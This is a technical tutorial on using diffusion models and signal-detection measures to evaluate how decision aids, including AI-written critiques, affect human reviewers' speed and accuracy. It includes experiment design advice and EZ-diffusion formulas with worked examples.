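For 90% accuracy, L is about 2.2. Reviewers with a drift rate of 0.10 need 88 seconds on average, and an aid that raises the drift rate to 0.15 cuts this to 39 seconds. For a thousand items, the aid reduces the work from about 24 hours to 11. With caution fixed at 10, the same increase in drift rate saved only two seconds. At a given accuracy, decision time is inversely proportional to the square of the drift rate, so raising the drift rate by half saves 56% of the decision time whatever accuracy the manager requires.

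T is also the shortest possible average time for evidence arriving at that rate. The diffusion model is the continuous form of the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for stopping data collection once the data reach a set level of reliability. George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed the test independently during the Second World War. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) explains that no other rule reaches the same accuracy with less evidence on average. A reviewer who forgets part of what they read would take longer to reach that accuracy.

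The formula leaves out non-decision time, which can reverse the result. Suppose the aid is in a panel that takes a minute to open and navigate. At 90% accuracy, the aid saves 49 seconds of weighing evidence, so reviewers would be 11 seconds faster without it. At 99%, it saves 125 seconds, so they would be 65 seconds faster with it. An aid can therefore slow reviewers down on routine checks but save them time on the most serious ones, which require higher accuracy.

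The formula fails more seriously when the drift rate differs between items. With the monitor, reviewers would never reach 95% accuracy, although putting the average drift rate of 0.175 into the formula gives a time of 43 seconds. As they become more cautious, their accuracy rises to about 92% and then falls back toward 90%, because further reading makes them more likely to choose the wrong answer on trials where the aid is wrong. Bogacz and colleagues show that when drift rates vary normally between items, the error rate can't fall below the share of items with negative drift. With a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.15, that share is 16%, so reviewers can't reach 90% accuracy. An analyst should check that reviewers can reach the target accuracy before quoting a time.

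### Statistical efficiency

An aid might save time and still leave reviewers far from the best they could do with it. Statistical efficiency compares their performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same evidence:

efficiency = d'² (observed with the aid) / d'² (ideal)

d'² (ideal) = d'² (reviewer alone) + d'² (aid alone)

The measure squares d' because d'² is proportional to the amount of evidence, by the square-root rule. An efficiency of 50% means people did as well as an ideal decision-maker would with half the evidence. Vision researchers have long used this ratio, which *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* traces to Barlow. They report efficiencies of up to about 50% for human perceptual decisions.

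For a reviewer with a d' of 1 and an aid with a d' of 2, the ideal combined d' is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. If the reviewer reaches 1.6 with the aid, efficiency is 1.6²/5, or 51%. The sum of squares holds when the reviewer and the aid make independent errors, the aid shows how strong its evidence is, and the decision weights each source in proportion to its d'.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants, people judged whether a speckled image was mostly orange or mostly blue. The dominant colour filled only about 52% of the pixels. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with a simulated aid that had a d' of 3 and was right 93% of the time, a figure given in the instructions. In two experiments, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength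 of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the other, it gave only the colour. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

In the first experiment, the aid raised the share of orange images that participants correctly identified from 82% to 90%, and lowered the share of blue images they wrongly called orange from 14% to 10%. But someone who always copied the aid would have had rates of 93% and 7%. The participants' average rates imply a d' of about 2.0 without the aid and 2.6 with it. The ideal with the aid was 3.6, so their efficiency was about 51%. Always copying the aid would have given an efficiency of 69%, and ignoring it 31%.

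Bartlett and McCarley also calculated the d' that each participant would have reached by following simple rules. The table gives the average difference between predicted and actual performance across the three experiments.

| Rule for combining the two judgements | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|
| Weight each source's evidence ideally | 1.00 |
| Weight the two sources equally | 0.92 |
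| Make the best use of the aid's colour alone | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either source favors it | 0.46 |
| Always follow the more sensitive source | 0.29 |
| Copy the aid on 93% of trials, at random | 0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by a coin flip | −0.27 |

Participants did better than they would have by flipping a coin and about as well as if they had copied the aid on a random 93% of trials. They probably did not follow that rule, because they disagreed with the aid more often than it predicts. Two other explanations fitted the choices equally well. People may have moved their criterion toward the aid's answer by about half the ideal amount, or they may have deferred to the aid at random, at rates that varied widely between people. Bartlett and McCarley found the first explanation more plausible.

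The strength ratings made no detectable difference. The aid raised d' by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without. Adding a confidence score to an aid can therefore lower its measured efficiency without making decisions worse, because it raises the best attainable d' without changing how well reviewers perform. So the benchmark has to match what the aid displays. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the method for an aid that offers only a yes-or-no verdict. For a reviewer with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3, the best attainable d' falls from 3.6 to about 3.2 when the aid gives only a verdict. An observed d' of 2.6 is then about 63% efficient instead of 51%.

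Later experiments by the same group found similar or worse use of aids. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, again with a 93% reliable aid, and did about as well as if they had flipped a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five face-matching experiments and found that people using a recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an automated aid do. This suggests that the poor results with aids do not come only from a general inability to combine two opinions.

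In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is where good advice is most valuable. People apparently rely on an aid somewhat more as it improves, but not by enough. The participants made quick judgements about simple displays, so the figures may not apply to someone reading an agent's log.

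Efficiency alone is not always enough to decide whether to adopt or reject an aid, so it needs to be reported alongside the gain over unaided performance. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The 60% aid did not improve performance, but people's efficiency with it was near the ideal because the best way to use such an aid is to mostly ignore it. By the sum-of-squares formula, a reviewer with a d' of 2 who ignores the aid completely is 94% efficient if the aid is 60% reliable and 25% efficient if it is 96% reliable.

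People can also score well by copying a good aid, as the 69% in the colour task shows. An organisation that employs reviewers as an independent check on a monitor would not want them to raise their efficiency this way, even if average accuracy improved.

The assumption of independent errors is another weakness, because a fluent but false argument may mislead both the reviewer and the model that critiques it. For a reviewer with a d' of 1 and an aid with a d' of 2, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the ideal combined d' from 2.24 to 2.0, which the aid achieves alone. The reviewer then has nothing to add, but an analyst who assumed independence would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had failed to use some of the evidence. Many oversight aids, such as logs and explanations, also give no verdict to score and so have no d' of their own. The measure therefore suits recommendations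 and alerts better.

### Workload capacity

Putting an aid on the screen gives reviewers something else to process, and this may slow them down even when the aid is right. Workload capacity tests for such a cost by comparing whole distributions of response times. The version that researchers have used for automated aids is

C(t) = ln F(t, no aid) / ln F(t, aid)

where F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t. A value of 1 means that the aid leaves their speed unchanged, a value above 1 means that they respond faster with it, and a value below 1 means that they respond more slowly.

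Suppose reviewers finish 50% of items within 20 seconds without an aid and 60% with it. C(20) is then ln 0.5 / ln 0.6, or 1.36. If they finish 95% within 60 seconds without the aid but only 92% with it, C(60) is 0.62. The aid makes the quick reviews quicker and the slow ones slower, and an average response time could hide both effects.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, used this measure to study reliability and task difficulty together. Students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Of the four shapes, two were easy to classify and two were difficult. On aided trials, a cartoon figure suggested an answer. Different figures represented an aid that was 82% reliable and one that was 50% reliable, which is no better than chance. There were two experiments, each with 36 participants who completed 1,200 trials apiece.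 In one, each session used a single aid or none, while in the other, trials with either aid and trials without one came in random order.

Correct suggestions did not make people reliably faster overall, as capacity did not differ significantly from 1 in either experiment, with either aid or at either level of difficulty. Incorrect suggestions slowed people down, but when each session had only one kind of aid, the slowdown was significant only for easy shapes. When the aids came in random order, incorrect suggestions reduced capacity whichever aid gave them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people had trouble keeping track of which aid was reliable and checked each suggestion instead.

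Difficulty affected capacity only in the experiment with separate sessions, where capacity was higher for difficult shapes than for easy ones. This fits the idea that people benefit more from help when they need it, but capacity was not significantly above 1 even for difficult shapes.

People also treated the two aids differently in the separate sessions. They were much less accurate when the 82% aid was wrong than when it was right, but with the 50% aid the difference was not significant. This is a reason to distrust drift rates reweighted from an unreliable aid to a reliable one. Zhang and colleagues excluded four people from this experiment because they were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, which was taken as a lack of engagement. Those four may instead have relied on the aid most, in which case the remaining data understate the harm from its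 mistakes.

The main weakness of this form of capacity is that it ignores accuracy. With the aids in random order, the 82% aid made people more accurate on difficult shapes than they were alone, but the capacity results don't show this benefit. More seriously, capacity can make a harmful aid look helpful. If an aid gave no information and only made reviewers less cautious, they would make more errors, but their capacity would rise above 1 because they would finish sooner. Capacity is a useful check on a fitted model because it needs no assumptions about drift or boundaries, but an analyst should read it alongside accuracy.

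### How much caution is worth its cost

None of these measures shows whether reviewers who take longer with an aid are wasting time. Whether extra caution is worth the time depends on what an error costs. Bogacz and colleagues discuss a simple rule, which Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz used in 1948, for weighing the two:

cost per item = (cost of a second × mean decision time) + (cost of an error × share of errors)

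The next table applies it to reviewers with a drift rate of 0.10. All losses are in seconds of reviewer time, first with an error counted as a loss of five minutes of work and then as a loss of an hour.

| Caution, a | Mean decision time | Errors | Cost per item, 5-minute error | Cost per item, 1-hour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 s | 27% | 104 | 991 |
| 20 | 76 s | 12% | 112 | 505 |
| 40 | 193 s | 2% | 198 | 258 |

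A reviewer with a caution of 40 takes eight times as long as one with a caution of 10. The extra time is wasteful if errors do little harm but clearly right if they do a lot. Bogacz and colleagues prove that the basic diffusion model has exactly one best distance between the boundaries for each way of weighing speed against accuracy.

In oversight, a missed flaw and a false alarm usually have different costs, so the last term has to become two. The first is the share of all items that are flawed but approved, times the cost of a miss. The second is the share of all items that are sound but rejected, times the cost of a false alarm. Raising both costs moves the boundaries apart. If only the cost of a miss rises, reviewers should demand more evidence before approving than before rejecting. If flawed and sound items are not equally common, the starting point should be different.

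Many studies of decision-making use another standard, the reward rate, which is the number of correct decisions per unit of time. The formula in *Optimal or not; depends on the task* divides accuracy by the average length of a trial, including the gaps between trials and any time penalty for errors. Maximising the reward rate makes sense for a participant trying to earn as many points as possible in an hour, but it can be absurd in oversight. Suppose each item takes five seconds of overhead and errors carry no penalty. Reviewers with a drift rate of 0.10 and a caution of 10 make about 1.6 correct decisions a minute. If they guessed almost at once, they would be right only 51% of the time but would make about six correct decisions a minute, along with nearly six wrong ones. An organisation that pays reviewers by the number of correct decisions, and does not penalise errors, encourages them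 to guess.

The best level of caution also depends on the drift rate, so a useful aid may rightly change how cautious reviewers are. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains why people who want to maximise their reward rate should gather little evidence when a task is very easy or hopeless, and more when it is in between. The cost rule gives a similar result. Suppose an error counts as five minutes of lost time and reviewers have a drift rate of 0.02 without an aid. They learn so slowly that they do best to decide after about two seconds, with accuracy barely above chance. If an aid raises the drift rate to 0.10, reading for longer becomes worthwhile, and the best average decision time rises to 37 seconds, with 79% accuracy.

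A researcher therefore can't call reviewers too cautious without comparing their fitted caution with the value that would be best given their drift rate and the stated costs. Many experiments don't allow this comparison because they tell participants only to be fast and accurate. *Time-varying decision boundaries* points out that this leaves unclear what participants are trying to optimise. Stating the costs is worthwhile because people respond to them. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, participants in a game changed how much evidence they required when the rewards for correct answers and the costs of errors changed.

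### Which measure to use

The choice depends on what someone has to decide about the aid and what they know besides reviewers' choices and response times.

| Practical question | Measure | Further information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which aid gives reviewers more information per second? | Gain in drift rate | When the aid was wrong, and its reliability in real use |
| How many hours will reviewers need to meet an accuracy target? | Time to fixed accuracy, plus non-decision time | The target, and how much drift varies between items |
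| How much of the aid's information do reviewers leave unused? | Statistical efficiency | The aid's own d', and how far its errors overlap with reviewers' |
| Does showing the aid slow reviewers down? | Workload capacity, read with accuracy | Unaided response times on comparable items |
| Are reviewers spending too long or too little on each item? | Fitted caution compared with the best caution | The costs of a missed flaw, a false alarm and a minute of work |

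If an aid clearly raises drift rate but has low statistical efficiency, the organisation may do better to train reviewers to use it than to buy a more accurate one. If the aid raises drift rate a lot on average but lowers it on trials where the aid is wrong, training reviewers to rely on it more would probably make its mistakes harder to catch.

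## Designing an oversight experiment that the model can analyse

In a hypothetical experiment on AI-written critiques, reviewers see a short arithmetic question with an AI's answer, and press one key if the answer is flawed and another if it is sound. In some blocks of trials, a one-line critique by a second model appears under the answer. One question is how much flour ten people need if a recipe for four uses 300 g. A sound answer is "10/4 is 2.5, so 750 g", and a flawed one is "10/4 is 2.25, so 675 g". A correct critique of the flawed answer is "10/4 is 2.5, not 2.25", and a wrong one is "There is no error".

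The items are small because the standard models assume that each response comes from one uninterrupted decision. Advice to keep decisions under about 1.5 seconds rests on the same assumption, but it may be stricter than necessary. In their planning guide, Boag and colleagues cite work in which standard models fitted slower and more realistic tasks well, with some responses taking up to about ten seconds. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (2023), an earlier review led by Boag, covers applications to air traffic control, driving and medical images. An oversight task with several steps, such as reading an agent's log, needs a different approach.

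### Choosing a question the model can answer

Boag and colleagues advise asking how a parameter differs between conditions. For example, a researcher could ask whether critiques raise the drift rate, or whether they make reviewers less cautious. The question "Do critiques help?" is too vague, because a fitted model gives only a set of parameter values.

To test whether critiques change reviewers' caution, the study needs to present aided and unaided trials in separate blocks, in an order that varies between reviewers. In the model, before each item appears, people decide how much evidence to require, so they need to know by then whether they will get a critique. If aided and unaided trials came in random order, reviewers could not set a different level of caution for each. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking can itself change how people use an aid, but a study with mixed trials could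 not answer the question about caution at all. Within an aided block, correct and wrong critiques should come in random order, so that reviewers can't tell in advance which they will get.

### How to code the responses

An analyst can use the two boundaries to represent "flawed" and "sound", a correct and an incorrect response, or following and overruling the critique. The table shows why the choice matters, using two invented reviewers who each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound answers. The critiques are right about 80 answers of each kind.

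| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80% | 80% |
| Flawed answers called flawed | 90% | 80% |
| Sound answers called flawed | 30% | 20% |
| Correct critiques followed | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong critiques followed | 20% | 60% |

Reviewer A is suspicious of every answer and ignores the critiques. Reviewer B doesn't lean toward "flawed" or "sound" overall but often follows wrong critiques. Coding the responses as correct or incorrect makes the two look identical. With flawed/sound coding, A's criterion is −0.38 and B's is 0, so only A seems biased. With follow/overrule coding, where a hit means following a correct critique, A's criterion is 0 and B's is −0.77, so only B seems biased.

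Correct/incorrect coding needs the fewest parameters and can be enough if reviewers have no bias. *Getting Started*, a textbook chapter on fitting diffusion models, points out that a starting bias rarely makes sense with this coding, because people can't lean toward the correct answer before they know which one it is.

Coding responses as follow or overrule measures deference directly. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the automation recommended Plan A and participants chose between Plan A and Plan B, so the criterion measured their bias toward agreeing. But this coding can't be applied to trials without advice, so the analyst has no unaided baseline.

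The safest method is to have reviewers press "flawed" or "sound" in every condition, and to record whether each answer is actually flawed and what verdict the critique gave, so that the analyst can derive the other codings later. Boag and colleagues also recommend that the boundaries represent the response options. To measure deference, the analyst lets the bias depend on the verdict, favouring "flawed" when the critique alleges a flaw and "sound" when it does not. If the answer and critique appear together, this should be a drift bias, because reviewers have not yet read the verdict when they start weighing evidence. If the verdict appears a second earlier, it can also shift the starting point.

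A drift bias toward the verdict is another way to describe the gap between aid-correct and aid-wrong trials. Suppose the drift rate toward the right answer is 0.29 without a critique, 0.48 with a correct one and 0.10 with a wrong one. The critiques moved the drift rate by 0.19 toward their verdict in both cases, and there is no sign that reviewers got better at checking the answers themselves. If the critiques had also drawn attention to the right step of the calculation, the average of the two aided rates would have been higher than 0.29.

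### Matching aided and unaided items

Flawed and sound answers can each come with a correct critique, a wrong critique or no critique, which makes six kinds of trial. A real critic tends to fail on hard answers, so the effect of its wrong critiques has to be measured against unaided reviews of the same answers. For example, reviewers working alone might be right about 80% of all answers but only 70% of those that the critic gets wrong. If seeing the wrong critiques lowers that 70% to 62%, the harm is 8 percentage points. Comparing the 62% with the overall unaided average of 80% would overstate the harm as 18 points.

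The researcher can have half the reviewers judge an answer with its critique and half without it. Comparing the same person in both conditions requires a second answer that is equally hard to judge but that the reviewer won't recognise. For example, scaling a recipe from six people to fifteen uses the same factor of 2.5 as scaling it from four to ten, so the answers to both questions can contain the same slip. The modelling guide by Strickland and colleagues describes a study that matched unaided trials to aided ones on item features and position in the block. Position matters because people get faster with practice and slower when they are tired.

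Another option is to write wrong critiques for randomly chosen answers, so that the answers with correct and wrong critiques are equally hard on average. But planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the critic's own. Using the critic's own mistakes with matched twins is more realistic but takes more work.

Some critiques will correctly identify an answer as flawed but locate the error in the wrong step. The researcher should decide in advance how to classify these critiques, preferably as a separate group, because they combine a correct verdict with misleading evidence.

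### How many trials each reviewer needs

Boag and colleagues conclude from simulation studies that about 200 trials per condition give reasonably precise estimates for one person, and that going beyond about 500 adds little. They also recommend items hard enough to produce error rates of 5% to 35%. At 5%, 200 trials yield ten errors, which is just enough to fit the model to the response times of errors as well as correct answers.

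A good critic makes few mistakes, so it is hard to reach these numbers for wrong critiques. In *Automation*, a study of imperfect decision aids, the aid failed on only six events. Participants without the aid were right on 97% of those events, so they made about one error for every five or six people. No response time model could estimate a person's drift rate from so little data.

A short calculation gives the best precision that a study could achieve. Laid end to end, N trials with an average decision time of T seconds amount to one observation of the running total lasting N × T seconds. The drift rate is the net movement divided by that time. With noise of 1, its standard error is

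SE(v) = 1 / √(N × T)

This assumes that the analyst knows the reviewers' caution, bias and non-decision time, so real estimates will be less precise. The table applies it to the critique experiment, where decisions take five seconds on average, each whole trial takes ten seconds, and half the answers are flawed.

| Critic's reliability | Wrong critiques in 400 aided trials | Of these, on flawed answers | SE of drift rate with wrong critiques | Aided trials needed for 100 wrong critiques | Time for those trials |
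|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 50 | 0.045 | 400 | 1.1 hours |
| 90% | 40 | 20 | 0.071 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 95% | 20 | 10 | 0.100 | 2,000 | 5.6 hours |

Suppose the researcher plants the wrong critiques at random, and they lower a reviewer's drift rate from 0.29 to 0.10. With 400 aided trials and a critic that is right 95% of the time, the margin of error is about 0.20, so the data would be compatible with no harm. With a critic that is right 75% of the time, the margin is 0.09, small enough to detect the harm in one person.

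Making the critic less reliable is therefore the easiest way to get more data, but it changes how people use the critiques. *Automated decision aids* compared aids that were 75% and 95% reliable in a simulated air traffic control task. The less reliable aid had smaller effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it less. A study with a critic that is 75% reliable would probably underestimate the harm from a better critic's rare mistakes.

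The researcher can instead have each reviewer complete more trials. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues collected 2,400 trials per person over two days, including 120 in which a 90% reliable aid failed. Boag and colleagues warn that people in long experiments get bored and become less cautious to finish sooner, and that some do not return for later sessions.

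Pooling data across people is another solution. If 60 reviewers each see 20 wrong critiques, the study has 1,200 such trials. This may be enough to estimate the average harm from wrong critiques, but not to identify reliably which reviewers follow them.

The model itself also helps. Reviewers don't know in advance whether a critique is wrong, so their caution should be the same on aid-correct and aid-wrong trials. The analyst can estimate caution from all the aided trials together and use the rare trials only for their drift rate. Boag and colleagues suggest that 50 to 100 trials per condition can be enough when only one parameter varies. On that basis, a reasonable plan for a 90% critic would be:

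| Critique | Flawed answers | Sound answers | Assumed accuracy | Expected errors per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 450 | 91% | 40 |
| Wrong | 50 | 50 | 62% | 19 |
| None | 200 | 200 | 80% | 40 |

A quarter of the unaided answers are matched to answers with wrong critiques. The 1,400 trials take just under four hours, or three sessions of about 80 minutes. Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should simulate reviewers with these parameter values, fit the model to the simulated data, and check that it recovers the values. If it doesn't, the plan needs more trials or a simpler model.

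### How many reviewers the study needs

A researcher who fits a model may need fewer people than one who analyses only accuracy or response time. Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy*, simulated experiments comparing two groups, one with a slightly higher drift rate. Each simulated person did 40 trials, with accuracy of roughly 90% and response times of about a second. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter needed this many people in each group:

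| Measure compared | People per group |
|---|---|
| Response time | 140 |
| Accuracy | 115 |
| Drift rate, estimated from both | 55 |

The fitted drift rate does better because it uses both response times and accuracy. A difference of two standard deviations between the groups' true drift rates produced a difference of only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in response time or accuracy.

Stafford and colleagues then made one group less cautious. When the drift rates were equal, tests on response time found a difference in nearly every large experiment, because the less cautious group was faster. When they made the group more cautious instead, tests on accuracy gave false alarms. Tests on the fitted drift rate did not have this problem. A critique that only made reviewers hurry could therefore look useful in a large study of response times, and recruiting more people would make this mistake more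 likely.

These figures are not a target for the critique experiment. Stafford and colleagues generated their data from the diffusion model, so the data were guaranteed to fit the model's assumptions, and they compared separate groups rather than the same people with and without an aid. They expect a similar benefit when each person does both conditions, but did not simulate that design. Forty trials per person can be enough to compare two group averages, but if the critic is right 90% of the time, only four of those trials would include a wrong critique.

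The right number of reviewers also depends on whether the researcher wants to compare conditions or people. Boag and colleagues note that studies comparing conditions within each person often use few participants and thousands of trials, because each participant is in effect a replication. A study of why some reviewers defer more than others typically needs 80 or more people, with around 200 trials each.

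### The timing of a trial

In the critique experiment, each trial could run as follows:

1. A small cross appears for a random interval, usually less than a second, so that reviewers can't anticipate the next item.
2. The question appears alone for three seconds.
3. The answer appears with the critique, if there is one, and the clock starts.
4. The reviewer presses F for "flawed" or J for "sound", which stops the clock and clears the screen.
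5. A short pause follows before the next trial.

Showing the question for a fixed time keeps most of the reading out of the response time. If reviewers could look at it as long as they liked, careful ones would work out the answer before the clock started and then seem to have a very high drift rate. Three seconds may still be long enough for some to do this, so a pilot study should compare it with a shorter preview.

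The critique has to appear with the answer because the standard model assumes a constant drift rate throughout the decision. If the critique appeared three seconds later, the drift rate would change partway through, and anyone who responded before then would not have seen it. The delay can also change how people use the advice. In *Is it auto or manual?*, Liang, Donkin and Newell (2021) had a recommendation appear automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter delay, people more often examined the recommendation and then disagreed with it.

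If reviewers can choose when to open the critique and do so mainly when they are unsure, the aided trials will contain harder answers than the unaided ones, and the critique will look less useful than it is. A study of when people seek help needs to give reviewers this choice, but a study of the critique's effect should show the critique on every aided trial.

Reading a critique takes time even if it is useless. Strickland and Heathcote's team showed a meaningless row of symbols in place of the advice, which keeps the layout the same but takes no time to read. A stricter comparison would use a sentence that restates the answer and is as long as the critique. Leaving the space blank is better if the researcher wants to know what an organisation would gain by adding critiques to its current screen.

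The data file should have a row for each trial, with the reviewer, condition, item, response and response time. It should also record the session, the trial number and when the question, answer and critique appeared, so that another researcher could reconstruct the experiment. Key presses are better than mouse clicks because reviewers can rest their fingers on the keys, which keeps the time needed to press them short and consistent.

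### Positive controls

Before interpreting what a critique did to drift rate or caution, the researcher should check that the model can measure these things in this task. Positive controls are changes with a known effect:

| What changes | What the researcher does | What should move |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or accuracy instructions | Asks for quick responses in one block and careful ones in another | Caution |
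| Base rate | Announces that 70% of a block's answers are flawed, or 30% | Starting bias |
| Standard | Tells reviewers to count rounding slips as flaws, or to ignore them | Drift bias |
| Difficulty | Mixes errors that are easy and hard to spot | Drift rate |

The evidence for the two bias controls comes from simple classification tasks. According to *What cognitive processes drive response biases*, changing how common each kind of item was shifted the starting point more than changing the payoffs did. Moving the cutoff between "low" and "high" items produced a drift bias instead. Ratcliff and McKoon found that item proportions affected both the starting point and drift bias, so a small drift bias in the base-rate blocks would not mean the control had failed.

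The instructions and base rates need their own unaided blocks, because reviewers must know about them in advance. Difficulty needs no extra trials, since the main experiment already includes easy and hard answers. The easy and hard answers should appear in random order, because reviewers may adjust their caution if they expect a block of hard ones.

If instructions to respond quickly change the fitted drift rate as much as the critiques do, the critiques' effect could come from a change in how hurried reviewers feel rather than from better information. If the instructions change neither accuracy nor response time, they were probably too weak to test the model.

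The sentence that restates the answer can serve as a negative control. It contains no evidence about whether the answer is right, so it should not raise the drift rate. If it does, part of the critiques' benefit may also come from something other than information, such as extra attention.

### Instructions, practice and pay

Boag and colleagues recommend telling participants to respond as quickly and accurately as possible. An oversight study should also state the penalty for each type of mistake. For example, a correct response might earn one point, a false alarm might lose one and a missed flaw might lose three.

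Aided and unaided blocks should use the same points scheme. In Strickland and Heathcote's experiment, participants lost nine times as many points for following wrong advice as for other errors. This penalty applied only in aided blocks, where it discouraged copying but could also have made people more cautious than the aid alone would have.

Reviewers should learn after each practice trial whether they were right, and continue practising until their performance is stable. Boag and colleagues give 80% accuracy as an example of a standard, but this would be too strict for answers that people judge correctly only 80% of the time. The practice trials should include wrong critiques at the same rate as the main experiment, so that reviewers don't spend the first block finding out how reliable the critic is.

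In the main trials, feedback after every response would keep reviewers learning and might make them slow down after errors. The model treats all trials of one type as repeated measurements of the same process, so changes like these distort the estimates. A summary at the end of each block is safer and still gives reviewers a reason to keep trying.

Researchers can use a pilot study to set the time limit. If most pilot responses take about six seconds, a 20-second limit would affect few real decisions but still stop reviewers from leaving the screen. A seven-second limit would cut off slow responses and might make reviewers decide on less and less evidence as time ran out, which would violate the standard model's assumption that their caution stays constant.

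### Exclusions and common faults

The researcher should set the exclusion rules before seeing the data. For simple tasks, analysts often discard responses faster than 150 to 300 milliseconds, but this cutoff is too low for checking arithmetic, because nobody can read an arithmetic answer in even half a second. Boag and colleagues prefer to sort the responses from fastest to slowest and discard those that come before accuracy rises above chance.

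This rule fails when reviewers copy the critique's verdict, because if the verdict is reliable, their quick answers are right far more often than chance. Liang and colleagues found signs of copying in participants' response times. Some people quickly agreed with a 70% reliable recommendation, while others made an effort to combine it with what they saw.

Deleting the copied responses would remove behaviour that the study is supposed to measure. But the diffusion model doesn't describe someone who never weighs the evidence, so the analyst should report how common these responses are and fit the model with and without them. Any rule that excludes people for poor accuracy should use only their unaided trials, because a rule that included aided trials would remove the reviewers most misled by wrong critiques.

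Very slow responses are harder to deal with, because a lapse of attention can take as long as a difficult decision. One common rule is to discard responses more than about three standard deviations above a person's own average, with the standard deviation estimated in a way that extreme values do not distort. Boag and colleagues urge caution about removing slow responses at all.

Online studies need particular attention to careless responses. Boag and colleagues describe a study in which Ratcliff and Hendrickson (2021) replicated several classic experiments online. In one experiment, almost half the participants made many fast guesses, had response times that were unstable over the session, or both. The conclusions from the diffusion model still largely matched those of the laboratory studies.

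The next table lists faults that can ruin the critique experiment and what the researcher would see in the data.

| Fault | Sign in the data | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Answers too easy | Fewer than ten errors in a cell | Calibrate the answers in a pilot |
| Answers too hard | Unaided accuracy near 50% | Calibrate the answers in a pilot |
| Time limit too short | Missing responses, and few slow ones beyond the main cluster | Set the limit from pilot response times |
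| Critique appears late | The verdict has no effect on the fastest responses | Show the answer and critique together |
| Learning, fatigue or boredom | Response times rise or fall steadily with trial number | More practice, shorter sessions and breaks |
| Copying | Fast responses that are nearly always wrong when the critique is wrong | State the cost of errors, and report copying separately |
| Critic fails on harder answers | Reviewers without critiques do worse on those same answers | Compare matched items |
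| Aided and unaided trials mixed at random | None | Use separate blocks |

An analyst could not detect the last fault from the responses, because a fitting program will return separate caution values for mixed trials if told to estimate them, even though reviewers had no way to set their caution separately.

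## Fitting the model and checking its estimates

After the critique experiment, the analyst uses the recorded choices and response times to estimate drift rate, caution and non-decision time. The quickest method is EZ-diffusion, a set of formulas that Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Raoul Grasman published in 2007. The formulas use only three summary figures, so the analyst can do the calculations on a calculator.

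### EZ-diffusion

The inputs are the share of correct responses (P), the mean response time in seconds (M) and the variance of the response times (Var). The guide to bmm, an R package for fitting psychological models, sets out the formulas. With the noise fixed at 1, they are

L = ln(P / (1 − P))

v = [L × (P²L − PL + P − ½) / Var]^(1/4)

a = L / v

t₀ = M − (a / 2v)(2P − 1)

If accuracy is below 50%, v takes a minus sign. The third formula rearranges the earlier formula for accuracy, and the last subtracts the mean decision time from the mean response time.

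Suppose a reviewer without critiques judges 80% of answers correctly, with a mean response time of 5.9 seconds and a variance of 15.3 seconds squared (a standard deviation of 3.9 seconds).

1. L is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.386.
2. P²L − PL + P − ½ is 0.887 − 1.109 + 0.3, or 0.078.
3. Multiplying the two and dividing by 15.3 gives 0.0071. Its fourth root is the drift rate, 0.29.
4. Caution is 1.386 / 0.29, or 4.78.
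5. The mean decision time is (4.78 / 0.58) × 0.6, or 4.9 seconds, which leaves 1.0 second of non-decision time.

The drift rate (v) and caution (a) depend only on accuracy and the variance of response times, not on their mean. This makes the method sensitive to a few very slow responses. If the phone rang during one of the reviewer's 200 trials and that response took 60 seconds, the variance would nearly double. The formulas would then give a drift rate of 0.25, a caution of 5.6 and an impossible non-decision time of −0.7 seconds.

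The guide to bmm shows the same problem by replacing 5% of 200 simulated decisions with random responses. The variance rose from 0.021 to 0.106, enough to lower the estimated drift rate by about a third at the same accuracy. By default, the package estimates the share of responses that didn't come from the decision process and corrects for it, which reduced the variance to 0.036. In an oversight study, this correction might also remove the quick responses of people who copy the critique, so the analyst should compare the results with and without it.

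Converting units incorrectly can cause an even larger error. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator for the formulas, warns that a variance in milliseconds must be divided by 1,000,000 to convert it to seconds. An analyst who divides by 1,000 will get a drift rate that is too low by a factor of 5.6.

EZ-diffusion also assumes that the reviewer starts halfway between the boundaries, and that drift rate, starting point and non-decision time do not vary between trials. In the earlier example, a red banner moved the reviewer's starting point from 5 to 7. If the analyst codes the responses as correct or incorrect and pools flawed and sound items, the formulas give a drift rate of 0.085 instead of the true 0.10. The banner would then seem to have reduced the reviewer's information by 15%, although it changed only the starting point.

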